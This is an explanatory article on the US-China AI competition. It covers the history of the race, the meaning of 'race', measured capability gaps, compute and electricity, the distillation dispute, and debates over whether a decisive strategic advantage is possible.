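# The US-China AI race: whether it will last and how it shapes national strategies

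## What is the US-China AI race, and how did it begin?

The US-China AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build, sell and apply the most capable artificial intelligence. It began in the mid-2010s, when both governments started to treat AI as a source of national power. It intensified in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest AI models, so most other countries have to decide whose technology to depend on, and how much.

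### Who competes, and over what

The two governments set the rules and supply much of the rhetoric, but companies do most of the competing. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba. The leading companies change quickly. In *AI Nationalism* (2018), the British technology investor Ian Hogarth named seven companies that took most of the commercial gains from machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data): Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. All seven were American or Chinese, as the leading firms still are, but Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not yet exist.

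All of these developers depend on chip makers. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the specialised chips that AI runs on, and factories in Taiwan make them. Huawei leads the Chinese effort to produce a substitute.

Models and chips get most of the attention, but the firms also compete for customers at home and in third countries, who are reluctant to switch once they have built their software around one supplier's models. Armed forces on both sides want AI for weapons, intelligence and cyber operations. The two countries also compete over standards, the technical and legal rules that products have to meet, which tend to follow whichever products spread first. In their 2025 AI Action Plan, Trump administration officials predicted that the side with the biggest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. The consultancy American Global Strategies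 (2026) quotes this prediction in its call for a sustained national effort. Robots are a newer area of competition. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), Chinese companies are ahead in putting humanoid robots to commercial use, and Washington has restricted imports of them on national security grounds.

### Five terms

A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A lawyer who asks the best version of ChatGPT to find the weak clause in a contract is using one. The program that completes words on the lawyer's phone keyboard is also AI, but it is far from the frontier. The frontier moves as models improve, so a model that led the field two years ago is unremarkable now.

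**Compute** is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. Chatbot companies limit how many messages users can send because each answer ties up expensive chips for a moment. Training a frontier model ties up thousands of these chips for weeks or months, so a government that wants to slow a rival's AI looks at chips first.

An **open-weight model** is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and controls access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model on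 its own servers without sending patient records to anyone, and the developer cannot later take the model back. Some open-weight models are far too large for a home computer, such as Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights that drew attention in 2026.

**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a shop wants a cheap assistant to answer customers' questions. It puts a hundred thousand typical questions to an expensive frontier model, saves the answers, and trains a small model to give similar ones. The small model gains some of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Developers routinely distill their own models, but the US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's AI unit, of distilling American models without permission on an "industrial scale". China's government calls the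 accusations unfounded.

An **export control** is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can be sent to certain countries or users. An American dealer can sell a server full of Nvidia's best chips to a university in Ohio without a licence, but to ship the same server to a university in Beijing, the dealer needs one from the US Commerce Department, which may refuse.

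### From AlphaGo to Kimi K3

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game long used in China to teach military strategy. Sixty million people watched live. In his essay's early list of events in the race, Hogarth called the match China's "Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. He noted that the Chinese army began to hold workshops on what the match implied for military command. In 2017 AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The authorities blocked live video of the match in China.

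In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which stated that AI "has become a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Both the goals and the admitted weaknesses have remained part of American debates.

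Hogarth's *AI Nationalism*, published the following year, gave the trend a name. It predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would push governments to fund national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent, and that an "accelerated arms race" would follow. Much of this happened. The essay also lists nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, from paying for research to nationalising companies. Export controls on chips are not on the list, though they became the main American instrument four years later. Hogarth did describe semiconductors, which those controls targeted, as arguably the weakest link in China's strategy.

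American official language hardened in the meantime. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, declared that "we must win the AI competition". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has quoted the passage as the epitome of AI nationalism. In October 2022 the Biden administration required licences for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later, so the chip controls came before the chatbot boom, although people now often discuss them as a response to it.

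For two years after that, most American commentary assumed that the United States had a comfortable lead. As Michael Froman describes it in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, China might have become the world's factory floor, but the West took some comfort in thinking that the United States was still ahead in AI. The Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek challenged this view in January 2025 when it released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1's results on mathematics and coding tests came close to those of OpenAI's best publicly available model. Investors had assumed that such results required enormous spending on American chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

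President Trump returned to office on the day DeepSeek released R1. Within the week he signed an order (Federal Register, 2025) making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and giving officials 180 days to write a plan. They published it on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The same day, Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), which added the commercial aim of getting other countries to adopt American AI, along with American standards and ways of governing it.

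Kimi K3 drew the most attention of any Chinese model in 2026. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July and published the weights later that month. K3 came near the best American models on popular benchmarks, though the company acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that it still trailed two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking skills with its British counterpart and reported that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models (CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes a similar lag in mathematics and suggests that both gaps could point to distillation, but a lab that had trained less on those subjects would show the same pattern. A White House official accused Moonshot AI of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using others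 remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government disputed this, and the company did not respond.

On 13 September 2026 Trump summed up the American view as "whoever wins AI, wins". Nine days later, at the United Nations, he repeated the line and said the United States was leading China "by a lot". Loreben Tuquero's *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (PolitiFact, 2026) had rated the same claim half true in January, because experts measured the US lead in models in months, though its lead in chips was much larger. Yet in September Trump also received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and the two agreed to open a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits".

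### "Super Intelligence" and superintelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so US government documents from after that date may use the new terms. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* has the full text. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Under the order, the new term covers exactly what US law already counts as AI, which is any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. That definition is broad enough to include spam filters. Older documents keep their wording, and the order asked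 for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days.

Researchers and AI companies use "superintelligence", one word and usually lowercase, to mean AI that does not yet exist and would be far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. In the first week of December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. In the researchers' sense, the ban would stop a possible future technology, but in the White House's sense it would outlaw existing software such as spam filters.

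Usage is mixed even inside the government. Lauren Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that calls an initiative the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to keep it too, and to reserve "SI" for models at or near the researchers' threshold. So an American official who promises to lead the world in Super Intelligence could mean chatbots in government offices or machines smarter than the people who built them.

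### What "race" can mean

The word "race" is similarly ambiguous. Some people mean a contest with a finish line, like the effort to build an atomic bomb before Hitler or to put a man on the Moon. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) uses these two examples to point out that the AI competition lacks an objective everyone would recognise when somebody reached it. The usual candidate is AI that is smarter than people, but no two companies define "smart" in the same way. The argument for a finish line is that the first country to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could dominate all its rivals, and then coming second would be worth very little. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is literally true only if something like this is right. Consultants who call the race "a marathon, not a sprint" expect it to take longer, but they still assume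 that it ends.

An arms race has no finish line, because each side builds in response to the other and neither can safely stop alone. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so all of them arm. Hogarth used "arms race" mostly as a figure of speech for any competition in which the value of what you have depends partly on being stronger than your competitor. Hogarth also saw a smaller, literal arms race in autonomous weapons and cyberattack, and there is evidence for that one. The Straits Times reports that at least seven Chinese university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. Critics object to the phrase "arms race". The AI Now Institute's essay argues that such talk presents AI as a zero-sum game whose winner gains economic, political and military dominance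 over everyone else. That is a fair description of much of the rhetoric, though most real arms races tend to leave both sides heavily armed and neither dominant.

The third meaning is ordinary commercial rivalry, like that between car makers or phone makers. It has no end either, but it can have several winners at once, and buyers get lower prices and better products. Much of what newspapers call the AI race is this kind of rivalry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other at least as hard as with anyone in China, and Moonshot AI priced K3 slightly below its American rivals and also gave the weights away.

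People switch between these meanings, often within one speech, but the importance of a lead depends on which one applies. A lead of a few months decides the race if there is a finish line and the leader crosses it within that time. In a competition for customers, a company that is a few months behind may still do well if it charges less.

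## How far apart are the United States, China and Europe?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the best American ones, with most estimates between four and nine months. Europe's best models trail both. The gap looks very different on other measures. American companies have many times more computing power, China adds electricity supply about ten times as fast as the United States, and ordinary users barely notice a difference between the two countries' chatbots. Lennart Heim, who studies AI policy, told TIME that the United States clearly leads on most metrics, but that the best metrics are ones we don't have.

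### What users prefer

Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes are turned into chess-style ratings. Researchers at Stanford University use these ratings in their annual AI Index, and in the 2026 edition they wrote that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, puts the gap in 2023 at 17%. Xataka's *Estados Unidos ha perdido casi toda su ventaja en IA* puts it at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.7% about a year later. So most of the narrowing happened before 2025, and the American lead was slightly larger in 2026 than a year earlier.

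A percentage is a poor way to express this gap because the zero point of Arena's chess-style scale is arbitrary, so only the difference between scores is meaningful. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a Chinese model. The 39-point difference implies that voters would choose the American model about 56 times in 100. This small edge applies only to the questions Arena's visitors ask. When both models answer an everyday question well, the votes cannot show which one would solve a much harder problem.

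Kimi K3 did even better with these voters in July 2026. It ranked first in front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the general text ranking, it beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

The AI Index counts 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones, all of them French. In 2025 the American count rose to 50 and the Chinese count to 30.

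### Months behind on harder tests

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

A new Chinese model's lag is the number of months since an American model first reached the same score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145 on the index in December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored about 147 in April, so DeepSeek had not quite matched a model that was more than seven months old. The gap also widened between July and December 2025, when four models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek all scored about 145 while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. Each score has a margin of error of around three points, so the four Chinese models were indistinguishable,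 but the American rise was real.

In 2026 the gap narrowed again for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, reached nearly the same figure by another method, using data from METR, a non-profit that rates models by the longest task, measured in human working time, that they complete half the time. Mozilla estimated that the best closed models could handle tasks that take an expert 8 to 12 hours, and that open models reached that level 4.4 months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, but the agreement with Epoch AI makes bias less of a concern.

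China's position has worsened by the end of the year. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In September the best open model was three points behind the leader, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its set of tests, so the increase from three points to 18 overstates how much the gap grew. Epoch AI compared Z.AI's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 and put the gap at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could reach nine, because Chinese labs are losing access to both the chips they rent abroad and the outputs of American models.

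Europe's best model on the Epoch AI index up to the end of 2025 was Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, with a score of about 135 in May 2025. That was roughly the level of a Claude model from the previous October, and below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had scored in January. Europe therefore trailed the American frontier by more than half a year and trailed China as well. The size of the gap depends partly on how Google DeepMind is counted, since it is based in London and Epoch AI lists its Gemini models as both American and British. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* leaves Europe out of the comparison, on the grounds that it has the money and talent but has shown no serious interest in competing.

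All these figures date models by public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. scaling01 also distinguishes how long ago American models were as good as today's best Chinese model from how long China will need to match today's best American one. The two are equal only if Chinese labs progress as fast as American labs did.

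### The government tests of Kimi K3

British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, but only on hacking. They asked it to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to CAISI, and K3 did so for none. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack consists of 32 steps that must be completed in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

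K3 was still the strongest open-weight model that the two institutes had tested. It beat GLM-5.2, the previous leader, on both tests, and it took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. The best American models did so in six or seven out of ten. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to test their full abilities, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. So for a criminal who can use only the public versions, the gap is probably smaller than the measured one.

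CAISI did not estimate the lag in months. Chris McGuire puts it at about six months in *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. That is a reasonable reading of preliminary results, but K3's overall cyber score rests on the V8 test alone, and nobody was defending the simulated network. AISI had earlier found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months before. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents these as figures for AI in general, but Clark (2026) makes clear in *Import AI 465* that the study covered only cyber skills.

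### Chips, money and electricity

The American lead in resources is much larger than the lead in models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that China has computing power equivalent to 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The 2027 figure includes Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. US-designed chips would provide about 65% of it. IFP finds that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese labs, even when rented capacity is included.

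China is further behind in making chips than in getting hold of them. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Europe has less than a tenth of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate in AI Futures Project's *Why America wins*, which gives China about 15% and all countries other than the United States and China about 10% combined. The estimate implies that the United States has about five times as much compute as China. IFP's ratio of 16 to one is more recent and compares the leading labs rather than whole countries.

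The gap in spending by large cloud companies is of a similar size. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would invest about $764 billion in 2026, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance about $102 billion. Europe has no cloud company of comparable size. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the Chinese figure, though the Stanford researchers warn that the Chinese figure probably excludes much state money.

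Electricity is the one input on which China is far ahead. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, or a constant draw of about 49 gigawatts. China could supply that with a fraction of the capacity it adds in a year, even though solar panels and wind turbines run only part of the time. But power is of little use for AI without chips. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that much American worry about China comes from treating resources as if they were already useful capabilities.

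### Who uses the models

Developers use Chinese models heavily but spend most of their money on closed models. Mozilla found that seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, according to the Linux Foundation.

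Downloads are an even weaker guide to influence than usage is, because few of the people who download the largest models can run them. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. Most people who want K3 will rent it from a company that has the hardware, so a single download may serve thousands of users or none.

ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week, according to 80,000 Hours. If nearly all of ByteDance's users are in China, they make up about 27% of the population, and the share of Chinese people who use AI must be higher because ByteDance has competitors. ChatGPT's total is worldwide, so it does not give a comparable share for the United States or Europe.

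### How 16 times the compute becomes 13 months

IFP has tried to explain why American labs are only about half a year ahead if they have 16 times as much compute. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, it calculated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, partly from experiments that DeepSeek published with R1, that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models. The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to what Epoch AI observes.

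The arithmetic is simple if progress is steadily exponential. For 16-fold to equal 13 months, the frontier must advance 13-fold a year, since 16 to the power of 12/13 is about 13. This is growth in effective compute, which combines more chips with software that gets more out of each chip. At that rate the frontier doubles every three and a quarter months, so every doubling of the advantage adds the same amount to the lead:

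| Advantage in compute | Lead |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3¼ months |
| 4-fold | 6½ months |
| 8-fold | 9¾ months |
| 16-fold | 13 months |

A lead of 6.5 months therefore corresponds to a fourfold advantage in compute. Chinese labs have a sixteenth of the compute but perform as if they had a quarter, so 80,000 Hours says distillation is like giving them four times as many chips.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the frontier advanced only 5-fold a year, 16 times the compute would give a lead of almost 21 months. At 30-fold a year, the lead would be less than ten months. The same advantage in chips therefore gives a shorter lead when progress is faster, though each month of that lead contains more progress.

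Trump's claim of leading "by a lot" holds for chips, but a lead of a year or more in released models would be about twice what the tests show. IFP thinks the United States would have roughly that lead if China learned nothing from American models. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months, which fits the evidence much better. Anthropic believes a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028, but only if the government tightens chip controls and stops distillation, both of which would benefit Anthropic commercially.

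One weakness of IFP's calculation is that it attributes the whole difference to distillation. ChinaTalk's analysis lists other ways a follower saves effort. Chinese labs can read about techniques American labs have already tested, and buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the original price. Stolen secrets may help too. Any of these could account for some of the difference. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

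### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials made increasingly large accusations during 2026. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Helen Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate, treated this as a breach of Anthropic's terms of service. On 23 April a White House memo, quoted in CNAS (2026), made accusations against entities based in China. By September Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months, and it attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

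China's embassy in Washington responded to the April memo by opposing "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. When American officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts were less absolute. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The article also carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show researchers and companies using American models to produce training data, with government encouragement. Some Chinese writers see the American campaign as a way to hold back competitors. Fudan University, in Shanghai,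 points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they helped to found for safety research.

There is little doubt that Chinese developers distill American models, but it is harder to tell how much of China's progress this explains. Distillation can be powerful. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the regularity of the Chinese lag is evidence of copying, since it looks like a cycle in which each American release leads to a Chinese copy a few months later. But a constant disadvantage in compute would also produce a regular lag, as the arithmetic above shows, so the regularity cannot settle how much distillation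 contributes.

Other researchers give Chinese labs more credit. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese papers. War on the Rocks attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a goal. It predicts that ending distillation would slow China but not stop it. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, examines what the accused labs asked Claude to do and finds the likely impact "very mixed".

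ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese press reports, he did so partly because imitation could close the gap but would make it hard to overtake. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which describes the ban, notes that Chinese labs lead the world in efficiency research but apply it mostly to products that imitate American ones.

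The lag during 2027 may give better evidence of how much Chinese labs rely on distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the lag grows well beyond seven months, IFP's estimate will look about right. If it stays where it is, Chinese labs were probably relying on distillation less than Washington thought. The result will be hard to interpret because the United States is also restricting those labs' access to chips.

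### How well does compute predict capability?

Training compute is a poor predictor of an individual model's capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, but scored 147 on the index against Kimi's 145. OpenAI's GPT-5 used roughly an eighth as much as Grok 4 and scored 150. The compute estimates for the two American models are uncertain because neither company publishes the figures, but they seem unlikely to be wrong by enough to hide a close relationship between compute and score.

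Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which is a year older and weaker, took about 5 × 10^26. Kaplan added that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

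Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because labs need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms. This is where Chinese labs are at the greatest disadvantage. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The 16-fold advantage may therefore matter mainly because it lets American labs test more ideas, and ideas are easier to copy than chips.

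How far software advances can be copied depends on what they consist of. Epoch AI warns in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that different assumptions can change some estimates of software progress almost tenfold. It also suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data, along with a few techniques that work better at larger scale. If data matters most, distillation is very valuable to China because it is a cheap way to get good data. If the large-scale techniques matter most, Chinese labs would gain less from knowing them, because they lack the chips to use them fully. IFP's estimate of 13 months is therefore much less certain than the lag of six or seven months that testers observe.

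## Are the United States and China trying to win the same thing?

The two countries' goals overlap only partly. The leading American companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at nearly all mental tasks, and many people in Washington believe that the first country to have it will dominate the rest. Several Chinese companies want AGI too. The Chinese government has put most of its effort into getting AI into factories, hospitals, phones and robots, though official language about more powerful AI began to change in the autumn of 2026. The value of a half-year American lead depends heavily on which of these goals turns out to matter.

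### The argument for a single finish line

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that the AI race has a finish line in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that once an AI system can do the work of an AI researcher, many copies of it would improve AI much faster than people can. This "intelligence explosion" would soon produce superintelligence. Its owner would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, enough to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

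Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a lead could do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. If military technology advances by ten years in each calendar year, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would open a gap of the same size. Aschenbrenner thinks the leading country could then defeat even a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and missile defences could stop whatever was left.

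By the same arithmetic, the half-year lead that testers measured in 2026 equals about five years of military progress, which is useful but much smaller than the gap in the Gulf War. Treating today's lead as decisive therefore also requires assuming that, in a fast enough intelligence explosion, a few months separate roughly human-level AI from something far stronger, and that the first superintelligences could win by hacking or with a limited number of drones. Aschenbrenner claims only that this is plausible.

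In the essay, Aschenbrenner treated China as a rival that might join the race late. He expected it to outbuild the United States in electricity and data centres and to steal American algorithms "once the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He admitted he did not know the party's intentions but advised Americans to assume a full Chinese effort.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adopted much the same view. MeriTalk reported that the commission's top recommendation, of 32, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission cited no evidence that China's government wanted AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz recounts this objection in an analysis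 for the research group Convergence Analysis, where he found that the Chinese Communist Party treats AI as one priority among many.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also want democracies to reach AGI before China. The Trump administration is more divided. Its adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as 80% of the world using American technology, which is a goal for market share, not for reaching AGI first.

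### Would being first be decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Mateusz finds four claims in the argument that the United States should race for one: that AI could in principle give a superpower that much power, that American dominance would be good, that the United States can get there soon enough for the attempt to be worthwhile, and that trying is still its best option after China reacts. People usually argue about the fourth claim and take the others for granted, although the third, about feasibility, is probably the weakest.

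The main reason to doubt that either country can win a lasting lead in AI is that knowledge spreads to competitors. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, so competitors knew what to pursue. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, concede that some military and industrial leads have lasted for decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing chips. Those leads rest on factories and craft knowledge that is hard to copy, whereas AI techniques spread through papers, access to the models themselves and staff who change jobs.

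Leaks are a good argument against a lasting lead in models like today's, but a weaker one if AI starts to improve itself, because the leader may pull further ahead in the four months it takes a follower to copy its method. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improvement is the strongest argument for a durable lead, but they doubt it would produce one, since returns usually diminish and chips and electricity would become the bottleneck. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the possibility more seriously, and suggest that coding agents which help to build the next AI systems may be an early stage of it. Nobody has yet shown how fast AI would improve itself, and most of the disagreement about decisive advantage is about that speed.

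A lead in AI might also not give a country military or political control over its rival. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. In Iraq, better technology destroyed the army within days in 1991 but did not let the United States remake the country after 2003. Disarming China might resemble the 1991 war, but world domination in Bostrom's sense would also require something like remaking the country.

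Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, just as other countries followed the United States in building the bomb. Sam Roggeveen qualifies this comparison in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* Being first with the bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, when Germany or Japan would have used it, but it is much less clear that coming second or third made a difference in the Cold War. On this view, whether AI is a race depends partly on how close the two countries are to war, as well as on how powerful the technology is.

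### Several races at once

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND think the focus on AGI leaves out most of the competition. Their *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025) lists five races.

| Race | What the two sides compete to do | Position, according to Kahl and Mitre |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Build the most capable AI, including AGI | The United States leads by months |
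| National security | Turn AI into military and intelligence power | China finds it easier to move commercial technology into its armed forces |
| Economy | Spread AI through industry while managing job losses | The United States leads in software, China in manufacturing and robots |
| Global technology | Get other countries to depend on one's chips, data centres and standards | American investment favours rich countries, and China is filling the gap elsewhere |
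| Race to the bottom | Keep up by cutting corners on safety | Both countries would lose |

Neither government wants to win the race to the bottom, which is a danger created by the other four races. A country could lead in innovation for years and still lose ground in the economy or in other countries' markets, and a policy that helps in one race can hurt in another. For example, selling more American chips abroad helps American technology spread but may help Chinese labs catch up.

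Kahl went further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), where he expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity" in which neither country wins outright. He argues that American firms, with their far greater computing power, may keep the lead in the most advanced services. Chinese firms would sell slightly weaker and cheaper technology around the world, and would do better at putting AI into machines and factories.

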